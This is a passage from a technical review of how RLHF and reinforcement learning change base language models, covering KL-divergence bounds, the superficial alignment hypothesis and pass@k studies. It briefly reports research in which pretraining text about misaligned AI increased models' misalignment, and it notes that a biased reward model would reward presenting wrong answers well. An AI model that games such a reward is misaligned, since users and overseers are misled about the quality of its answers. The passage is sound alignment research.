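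They also point to a fine-tuning method that minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction and gives comparable results, though it isn't equivalent to RL. They conclude that RLHF works because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward. That goes too far as an answer to whether human feedback is the main signal or a refinement. Their argument shows that a developer could reach p\* without RL, but the reward still determines what p\* is. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, keeps the Bayesian account and describes the reward as evidence to which the model has to conform, and evidence can overturn a prior as well as adjust it.

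### What the formula leaves open

Any change to a model can be written as an update of this kind. For any other model q, if the reward of each answer y is β log(q(y)/p₀(y)), the formula gives q as the best model. The starting point could even be an untrained network and q a fluent one, in which case the reward would contain everything the network had to learn about language. "Reweighting the base model" can therefore describe either a correction to its style or a complete replacement, so the argument has to be about the size of the change.

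OpenAI's light penalty for InstructGPT allowed an enormous change. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward, which means people would prefer that answer 73% of the time, multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At the optimum, the model would almost always give its top-scoring answer (setting aside the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in). A run of 256,000 episodes almost certainly ended far short of that, so the length of training probably limited the change more than the penalty did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a chosen distance. It cites a finding that, at a given distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward.

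The formula also describes only where training would end with unlimited samples. In practice, RL depends on the starting model's coverage. This dependence is a better theoretical reason than Bayes' rule to expect RLHF to work mostly with behavior the starting model already produces occasionally.

### How far RLHF moves a model

Best-of-N sampling, in which a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, gives a sense of scale for KL values. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, high values are more common, with a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

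$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression, which researchers had commonly treated as the exact distance, is only an upper limit. If a model has only two equally likely answers, always picking the better one is a change of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the distance can't exceed that however many samples the developer takes. The expression is nearly exact when each answer is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include duplicates, as with long answers.

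They also limit how often the chosen answer can beat a fresh one from the starting model. The fresh answer is one of n + 1 random answers, so it is the best of them with probability at least 1/(n + 1), counting ties in its favor. The chosen answer therefore wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| Samples (n) | KL, at most (nats per answer) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 85.7% |
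| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |

A model can therefore win nearly every comparison after a small change. Over a 300-token answer, 5.9 nats is about 0.02 nats per token. The table assumes a judge who always agrees with the reward, and human judges are much noisier. It still shows why a high win rate is weak evidence that a model has changed much.

RLHF can move a model further than this. If training has improved the objective J at all, the gain in reward must exceed β times the KL. For a one-point gain at OpenAI's setting, the KL could therefore be up to 50 nats, and best-of-N sampling would need around 10²² samples per prompt to match that upper limit. Some of the distance RL covers also appears to be wasted, because several studies that Beirami and colleagues cite found that best-of-N often achieves a better win rate than RL at the same KL.

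Measurements from real runs show steeply diminishing returns. Korbak and colleagues report a finding by Bai and colleagues that, throughout RLHF training, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. Quadrupling the distance only doubles the gain. They list this as something that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain, but the formula does predict it in one simple case. If the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

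$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma \sqrt{2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

At 2 nats, the average answer would then score two standard deviations higher, which puts it among the best 2.3% of the starting model's answers. At 8 nats, it would be better than all but about one in 30,000. These figures are for optimal models at different values of β, and a single training run may not follow the same path.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

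The best-known empirical case for refinement is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which is mostly about SFT. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers ran SFT on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model with 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens, and used no RL. Three-quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others.

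Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

The last of these comparisons is the cleanest because both assistants started from the same base model, and it supports choosing examples carefully over collecting more of them. The result against DaVinci003 is less informative about RLHF because the base models differed, so LLaMA's pretraining may account for some of LIMA's lead. Zhou and colleagues also didn't try adding RLHF to LIMA, which would have directly tested what human feedback adds. The prompts mostly asked for advice, explanations and creative writing, where fluency and organization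 matter a lot.

Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. The fine-tuned model answered a question, always choosing its most likely token. For each token in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, then checked how highly it ranked that token. For Llama 2 and its chat version, averaged over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

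The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the start of a refusal. Once the answer to a question about dog breeds began with "Thank you for asking! The", the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were mostly the base model's first choices too. The differences were greatest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models that had been through SFT but not RLHF, which suggests that RLHF didn't change the choice of tokens much more than SFT does.

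They then tried to get the same behavior without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts instructions and three example answers before each question. On a test of 1,000 instructions, URIAL with good base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

URIAL is strong evidence that a base model already has most of what it needs for ordinary chat. The token counts are weaker evidence. At every position, the base model continued text that the fine-tuned model had started, so it never had to find a good approach on its own. If disagreements were independent, a base model that agreed on 77.7% of tokens would produce the same 100-token answer about once in 90 billion tries. Real disagreements cluster near the start, which makes a match more likely, but a different start can also lead to an entirely different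 answer. In the parity experiments, the model's choice after the first token determined whether it guessed or worked out the answer.

### Tests of the hypothesis since 2024

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a few examples are enough on tasks with right and wrong answers. They ran SFT on Llama and Mistral base models with between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps. Accuracy P grew as a power of the number of examples D:

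$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but accuracy showed no sign of leveling off after a few hundred examples. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes continued to fall.

Their most useful experiment trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K's problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o judged the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's better 0.24% of the time. LIMA's own evaluation relied on preferences of this kind, from people as well as a model. RLHF using a reward model with the same bias would train an assistant to present wrong answers well.

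Raghavendra and colleagues also tested knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. They first trained one copy of the model with SFT on older two-step questions, such as naming the father of a particular singer. They then supplied the new facts either by further SFT or in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Facts taught by SFT: one step | Facts taught by SFT: two steps | Facts in the prompt: one step | Facts in the prompt: two steps |
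|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65 | 37 | 49 | 34 |
| After SFT on two-step questions | 81 | 55 | 86 | 71 |

Some of this gap is about format. A base model that answers only 49% of one-step questions when the fact is in the prompt probably isn't answering in the expected way. In a better comparison, both models had SFT on the new facts and then saw them again in the prompt. Both answered every one-step question correctly, having trained on those answers, but on two-step questions the base model scored 51% and the other model 71%. The second model's earlier fine-tuning had improved how it used facts it had just learned. This shows that fine-tuning can do more than set a style, but the experiments used no RLHF, so they don't show that human feedback can do the same.

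*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment by adapting only a base model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. The adapted model reproduced an aligned model's safety and lack of toxicity, but fell short of it on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

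In 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed replacing the vague word "superficial" with a number of bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

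Here T is the task, δ the required score, and P_θ a program that can use the weights θ of a pretrained model. The program may contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, and all of these count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Some of the programs they found are very short. One of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the three pretrained models they tested exceeded 29.6% unaided. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, reached 78.4%. The method gives only upper limits on the length needed, since a shorter program may always exist.

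This definition partly answers the earlier criticisms. A score that keeps rising with more examples means only that higher scores need longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to adapting only the last layer, because other methods gave both shorter programs and better scores. But the definition also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because it counts the length of the finished program and ignores the work of finding it. It also treats a short instruction that unlocks good reasoning the same as one that changes the tone.

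They also compared models before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely helped, because the model already performed close to its best. In their interpretation, fine-tuning made existing abilities much easier to reach. But the best score they could get from another model, SmolLM3, with any program they tried rose from 58.4% before fine-tuning to 82.8% after it. Both models' fine-tuning data included training examples for GSM8K, which could explain part of the change. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training or RL.

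### Why people preferred InstructGPT

The strongest evidence that human feedback contributes a lot is still OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

Prompting alone can close part of that gap. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and OpenAI used the better result. The table converts the preferences for InstructGPT over each alternative into points on a reward model's scale, using the function σ from OpenAI's training.

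| 175-billion-parameter alternative | InstructGPT preferred | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with the best prompt | 71% | 0.90 |
| GPT-3 after SFT | 73% | 1.02 |

The prompt closes about half of the gap. RL accounts for about one point, the distance between the SFT model and InstructGPT. Together these would leave nothing for SFT to add beyond the prompt, but contractors rated the SFT model above the prompted one. The margins of error, 2 to 4 percentage points, could explain some of the mismatch, and human preferences don't have to add up exactly. A cautious reading is that RL improved people's ratings at least as much as SFT did beyond what a good prompt achieved.

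That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the reward stage also added human work. Contractors ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as SFT had used. A fairer test would have had them spend the same amount of time writing more example answers.

The content of the human data clearly mattered. Much of what the contractors supplied was information about what people wanted from the model. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, with about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, and they also preferred the SFT model to both. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the public collections concentrate on tasks such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming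 made up about 57%.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model did not necessarily know more than GPT-3. When OpenAI asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 answered in about half of its attempts, but in one it produced multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT gave an explanation, which was slightly wrong. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in French, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. Both models' knowledge of code and French must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

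InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in accuracy as well as manners. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. A user would reasonably call InstructGPT a more capable assistant, even if GPT-3 could have produced the same answers.

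Other abilities got worse, so OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the RL stage. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward without fully restoring reading comprehension. InstructGPT suggests a limit to Beirami and colleagues' claim that a small KL implies a model largely keeps its abilities. OpenAI measured the KL on answers to customers' prompts, and a small change there doesn't guarantee a small change on other kinds of text.

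### Human preferences in pretraining

Developers can use human feedback during pretraining, and without RL. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested several ways of using it from the start. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the pretraining text and the language model learns to predict tokens given the score. A user can then ask for the kind of text that scores well. The model still trains on offensive text and buggy code, but learns to associate them with low scores.

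Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, including with prompts designed to provoke it, and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. It also satisfied the preferences much better than standard pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which Korbak and colleagues describe as learning undesirable behavior and then unlearning it.

Conditional training has much the same kind of target as RLHF. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given that it is good is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that it is good. This is p\* again, with exp(r/β) equal to the probability that the text is good. RLHF approaches the target by sampling and scoring answers, while conditional training learns it by prediction, with a signal on every token. In conditional training, human preferences shape all of pretraining without any RL, so how much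 comes from human feedback is a separate question from how much comes from RL.

Pretraining text that nobody has scored can also affect a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models' behavior more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Fine-tuning weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

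This controlled comparison is good evidence that the text caused the difference. But the developers deliberately increased the amount of such text, and ordinary web pages may have a smaller effect. The models were fine-tuned with SFT and DPO, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference would remain after a long RL run. They were also much smaller than the models behind current assistants.

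### Which stage sets a model's dispositions

The Bayesian formula helps explain how fine-tuning could weaken an effect without removing it. Suppose two models misbehave in 45% and 9% of cases, and the same fine-tuning divides each model's odds of misbehavior by ten. Their rates fall to about 7.6% and 1.0%. The difference has shrunk from 36 percentage points to less than 7, but the first model still misbehaves nearly eight times as often. An evaluation with a hundred questions might not detect the remaining difference, even though it would matter over millions of conversations.

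In practice, fine-tuning also provides strong evidence about some situations and almost none about others. LIMA's 1,000 examples included only 13 prompts with harmful or toxic content. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Where fine-tuning provides little evidence, a model's behavior presumably stays closer to what its pretraining text made likely.

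Human feedback can also teach something different from what its designers intended. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3. Without that prompt, the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and the resulting model was better at following instructions but not consistently less toxic.

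However, dispositions from fine-tuning aren't always shallow. Raghavendra and colleagues first tried to teach their new facts to the released chat version of Llama 3, which had learned to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. Further SFT couldn't overcome the refusals without damaging the model's behavior in other ways, so they used the base model instead. Pretraining text therefore seems to set a model's starting tendencies and to matter most where later training is limited, but extensive and consistent fine-tuning can establish behavior that a thousand new examples may not undo.

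## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to the base model

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has raised models' scores in mathematics and programming, but it may have done this by making models more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally, without adding new abilities. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and comparing their pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

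### The pass@k test

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, called pass@64, is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, users will notice a large improvement. But the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts, so RL may have made it more reliable without adding a new ability.

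In general, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem with success rate p. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers among 64 attempts, pass@8 comes to 24%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

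RL can lower that average. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, the base model might solve the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | Base: first | Base: second | Base: average | Trained: first | Trained: second | Trained: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 90% | 0.1% | 45% |
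| 4 | 59% | 8% | 33% | 100% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 16 | 97% | 28% | 62% | 100% | 1.6% | 51% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 61% |

The trained model easily outperforms the base model when each gets one attempt, but does worse when each gets 16. Researchers call this kind of change sharpening, because training concentrates the model's probability on answers it already tended to give.

### Base models that catch up

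In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with many attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The base models took the lead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. One trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

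Results for individual problems support the same conclusion. The base model also solved almost every AIME 2024 problem that the RL-trained model solved. On Minerva, RL raised the success rate on many problems from low to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved. In a separate run on 2,000 harder competition problems, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

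Yue and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap with the base model. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, as did raising the randomness of the trained model's sampling until its output was as varied as the base model's, but neither was enough. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Six RL algorithms gave almost the same results, and with all of them the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

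Distillation, by contrast, produced a Qwen model that beat its base model at every k after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model reasoning it lacked, but that current RL methods can't. However, R1 was made by applying RL to a much larger base model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new reasoning came from that base model or from RL.

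Their test of probabilities is less convincing. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. They take this to mean that the base model could already have written them. But perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token, so it can hide a single unlikely choice. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one choice to which the base model gives a probability of one in a thousand. That choice adds 6.9 nats to the answer's total surprisal and raises its perplexity by only 0.7%, yet the base model would need about a thousand attempts to make it.

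### Which habits RL amplifies

Without access to Qwen's pretraining text, outsiders can't tell where these abilities came from. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Their pretraining text included three sets of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary sentences. They could therefore tell from the format of a model's answer which set it resembled.

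When trained with PPO on GSM8K problems, the smaller model switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the data. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end.

RL usually settled on the most accurate format, even when another was more common. One base model used OpenMathInstruct1's format 62% of the time and TinyGSM's 28%, and RL still converged on TinyGSM's. The parity proof described earlier predicts this, since each round of training multiplies a method's odds by its relative accuracy. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, RL settled on that format even though TinyGSM's was more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.

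RL also did more than select a format. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved, and training on GSM8K raised scores on harder competition problems. Neither result required a solution that the base model couldn't have written, but the transfer suggests that RL strengthened general working habits, because memorized GSM8K answers wouldn't have helped on other tests.

### Rewards given at random

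If RL mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, an uninformative reward might work too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

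In theory, a model should learn nothing from a random reward. The reward doesn't depend on the answer, so updates that raise an answer's probability and updates that lower it cancel out on average, and the expected policy gradient is zero.

Clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO put on each update, might explain the gain from random rewards. With the usual limit of 20% in either direction, a token that starts at 90% probability can fall to the lower limit of 72% but can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards could therefore push the model toward whatever it already tends to write, which for Qwen is often reasoning in the style of code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

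Another possible cause is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers considers the clipping effect too small to matter and reports gains in strong models from other families.

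*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by replacing the problems with strings of random tokens. Its researchers trained models on these strings using random rewards, with or without a preceding instruction to solve a math problem. Results with and without the instruction differed sharply for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

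Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right, partly because their experiments used different prompts and models. But in the original experiment, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Any experiment that relies on Qwen's mathematics models and MATH-500 therefore needs a random-reward run for comparison. This includes the experiment described earlier, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem.

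### Twenty-nine repaired problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards when always generating the most likely token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
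| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29, so RL had not made any of them newly solvable. But the base model solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts, so they were never far beyond its ability. The sample is also small. Even if a tenth of all repaired problems were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

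In a separate run, Du and colleagues found that most of the early gain came from formatting. They graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's answers in two ways. Strict grading, like the reward, required the right number inside a particular tag, while lenient grading required only the right number.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
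| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RL, with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The last row comes from an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activity from every stage of the run, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. The features that RL strengthened responded mostly to line breaks between steps, arithmetic operators and the symbols around formulas. When the researchers added those features to the original model's activity, the original model scored about as well as the RL-trained model.

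Longer training had a broader effect. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. The margins of error published for the shorter run imply that the researchers tested it on about 120 problems. If they used as few for the longer run, part of the rise could be chance.

Worked examples in the prompt provide another comparison.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
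|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL | 76.0% | 61.4% |

A better prompt achieves nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on the harder MATH-500. Formatting is therefore a good explanation for RL's effect on easy problems, but it doesn't explain most of the gain on harder ones. The rest of that gain could come from solving problems the base model already solved some of the time more reliably, or from solving problems it couldn't solve at all.

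### Evidence of new abilities

The best evidence that RL adds abilities comes from tasks that base models can hardly do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for an unusually long time, improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models did badly. Bansal and colleagues' GRPO-only runs, described earlier, also raised pass@32.

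In another 2025 experiment, which Qu describes, researchers taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). The models then learned through RL to combine the functions, and could do so in new settings. This result is hard to explain if RL only makes models favor answers they already gave.

Some of the other evidence comes only from small values of k. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B kept a wide lead over their base models as k grew, but the test stopped at k = 16. Many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found, where the base model overtakes the RL-trained one, occurred at larger values of k.

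*KARL* (2026) raises the same difficulty. KARL is an agent that Databricks trained from the model GLM 4.5 Air to search large collections of documents. In one task, the agent writes a report from biomedical abstracts, and a grader scores how many of the required facts it covers. After three rounds of RL, a single attempt by the agent matched the best of eight attempts by the starting model, and the agent's best of two scored higher than the starting model's best of sixteen.

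Sharpening alone could produce this result, though Databricks presents it as evidence against sharpening. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a pass/fail task from 5% to 50%. The trained model would then have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, compared with a 56% chance for the starting model in sixteen attempts. The biomedical score is also graded rather than pass/fail, so a higher score can reflect more complete reports rather than newly solved problems.

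Databricks' other evidence comes from questions with a single right answer. The starting model had failed some of these in all 16 attempts, and Databricks left those questions out of the training data. After a round of RL, 37.2% of them were partly solved. But Databricks gives no comparison with a second set of 16 attempts by the starting model. If that model had a 3% chance of solving each question on each attempt, it would solve about 39% of them at least once in a second set, without any training. Some of the questions were presumably much harder than that, so RL probably did help, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

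RL may still add most to agents, because their tasks need many steps. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 60% of the time. It completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@128 is about 0.5%. If RL makes each step 95% reliable, the model completes the task in 36% of attempts. This is sharpening at the level of single steps, since the base model could already perform each one, but the model can now complete a whole task that it almost never completed before.

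### Zhang's reconciliation

Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities to the base model on some problems but not on others. To show this, they needed to know everything a base model had been trained on, so they generated all of its training text.

Each problem starts as a graph that records which quantities depend on which others. A program turns the graph into a story about, say, animals in zoos or teachers in schools. In a zoo story, the north zoo might have 4 elephants, the south zoo 3 more than the north, and the east zoo twice as many as the south. Finding the number in the east zoo takes two arithmetic operations, and the researchers make problems harder by adding operations. Because the program has the graph, it can check each step of a solution. An answer counts as correct only if every step and the final number are right, which largely rules out lucky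 guesses.

The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Close to its maximum | Pass@1 rises, but pass@128 doesn't, whichever range RL used |
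| 11–14 operations | Above zero | Pass@128 rises when RL uses 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Near zero | Pass@128 rises when RL uses 11–14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. According to Zhang and colleagues, RL can produce such a gain only if pretraining covered the task lightly enough to leave something to learn, and if the RL problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Problems with 17–20 operations were too hard to train on, presumably because almost every attempt failed and GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

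On this account, Yue and colleagues found only sharpening because they tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily. The experiments that found new abilities used tasks with little coverage in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to select problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves within k attempts, and to repeat the selection as the model improves.

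The next experiment varied how much of the pretraining text came from a second kind of story. The text included problems of 2 to 20 operations in the first kind, but only the simplest two-operation problems in the second. RL then used equal amounts of both. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, RL couldn't transfer the skill of solving longer problems to it. At 1%, RL worked even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. On the harder problems, many correct solutions had a different structure from those in the first kind of story, so the model was doing more than copying old solutions with new names.

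Next-token prediction also helped on problems at the limit of the model's ability. The researchers divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training, which uses next-token prediction, and RL, with both stages using problems with 11–14 operations. On the hardest problems, the combination did 10.8% better than RL alone. Mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while a larger share of RL worked better on those with 15–20.

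These models are tiny and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the thresholds, such as 1% coverage, may not apply to larger models. The base model's pass@128 on the hardest problems was also slightly above zero. Still, RL made the model much better at problems longer than any it had trained on, which is what most people would mean by a new ability.

### A check with strings of digits

Qu's experiments test how far this account holds. Some of the models had mastered every skill in a task and still gained nothing from RL. The task uses two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 52741 into 27415 and then 57415. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

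| Model and training before RL | Pass@1 before and after RL | Pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, each operation separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

The Qwen results with combined examples support Zhang's account. With 100 examples, the model was at the edge of its competence, and RL more than doubled pass@64. With 300, it had less left to learn, and most of the gain was in pass@1.

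The first row is harder to reconcile with the advice from Zhang and colleagues that developers need only seed the basic skills in pretraining. The results probably differ because their models had already practiced long chains of operations in the other kind of story, whereas Qwen had never seen the two operations combined. Combining steps seems to be a separate skill that a model also has to learn.

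Gemma had never been trained on the operations combined either, but it improved. Before RL, it had failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. RL may therefore still have correct answers to reward when a model's pass@64 on a test set is zero.

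Testing basic skills separately can also mislead. Some models that had seen the second operation only in combined examples almost always failed to perform it alone, yet after RL they solved 17% to 40% of the combined problems.

### Weaknesses of the test

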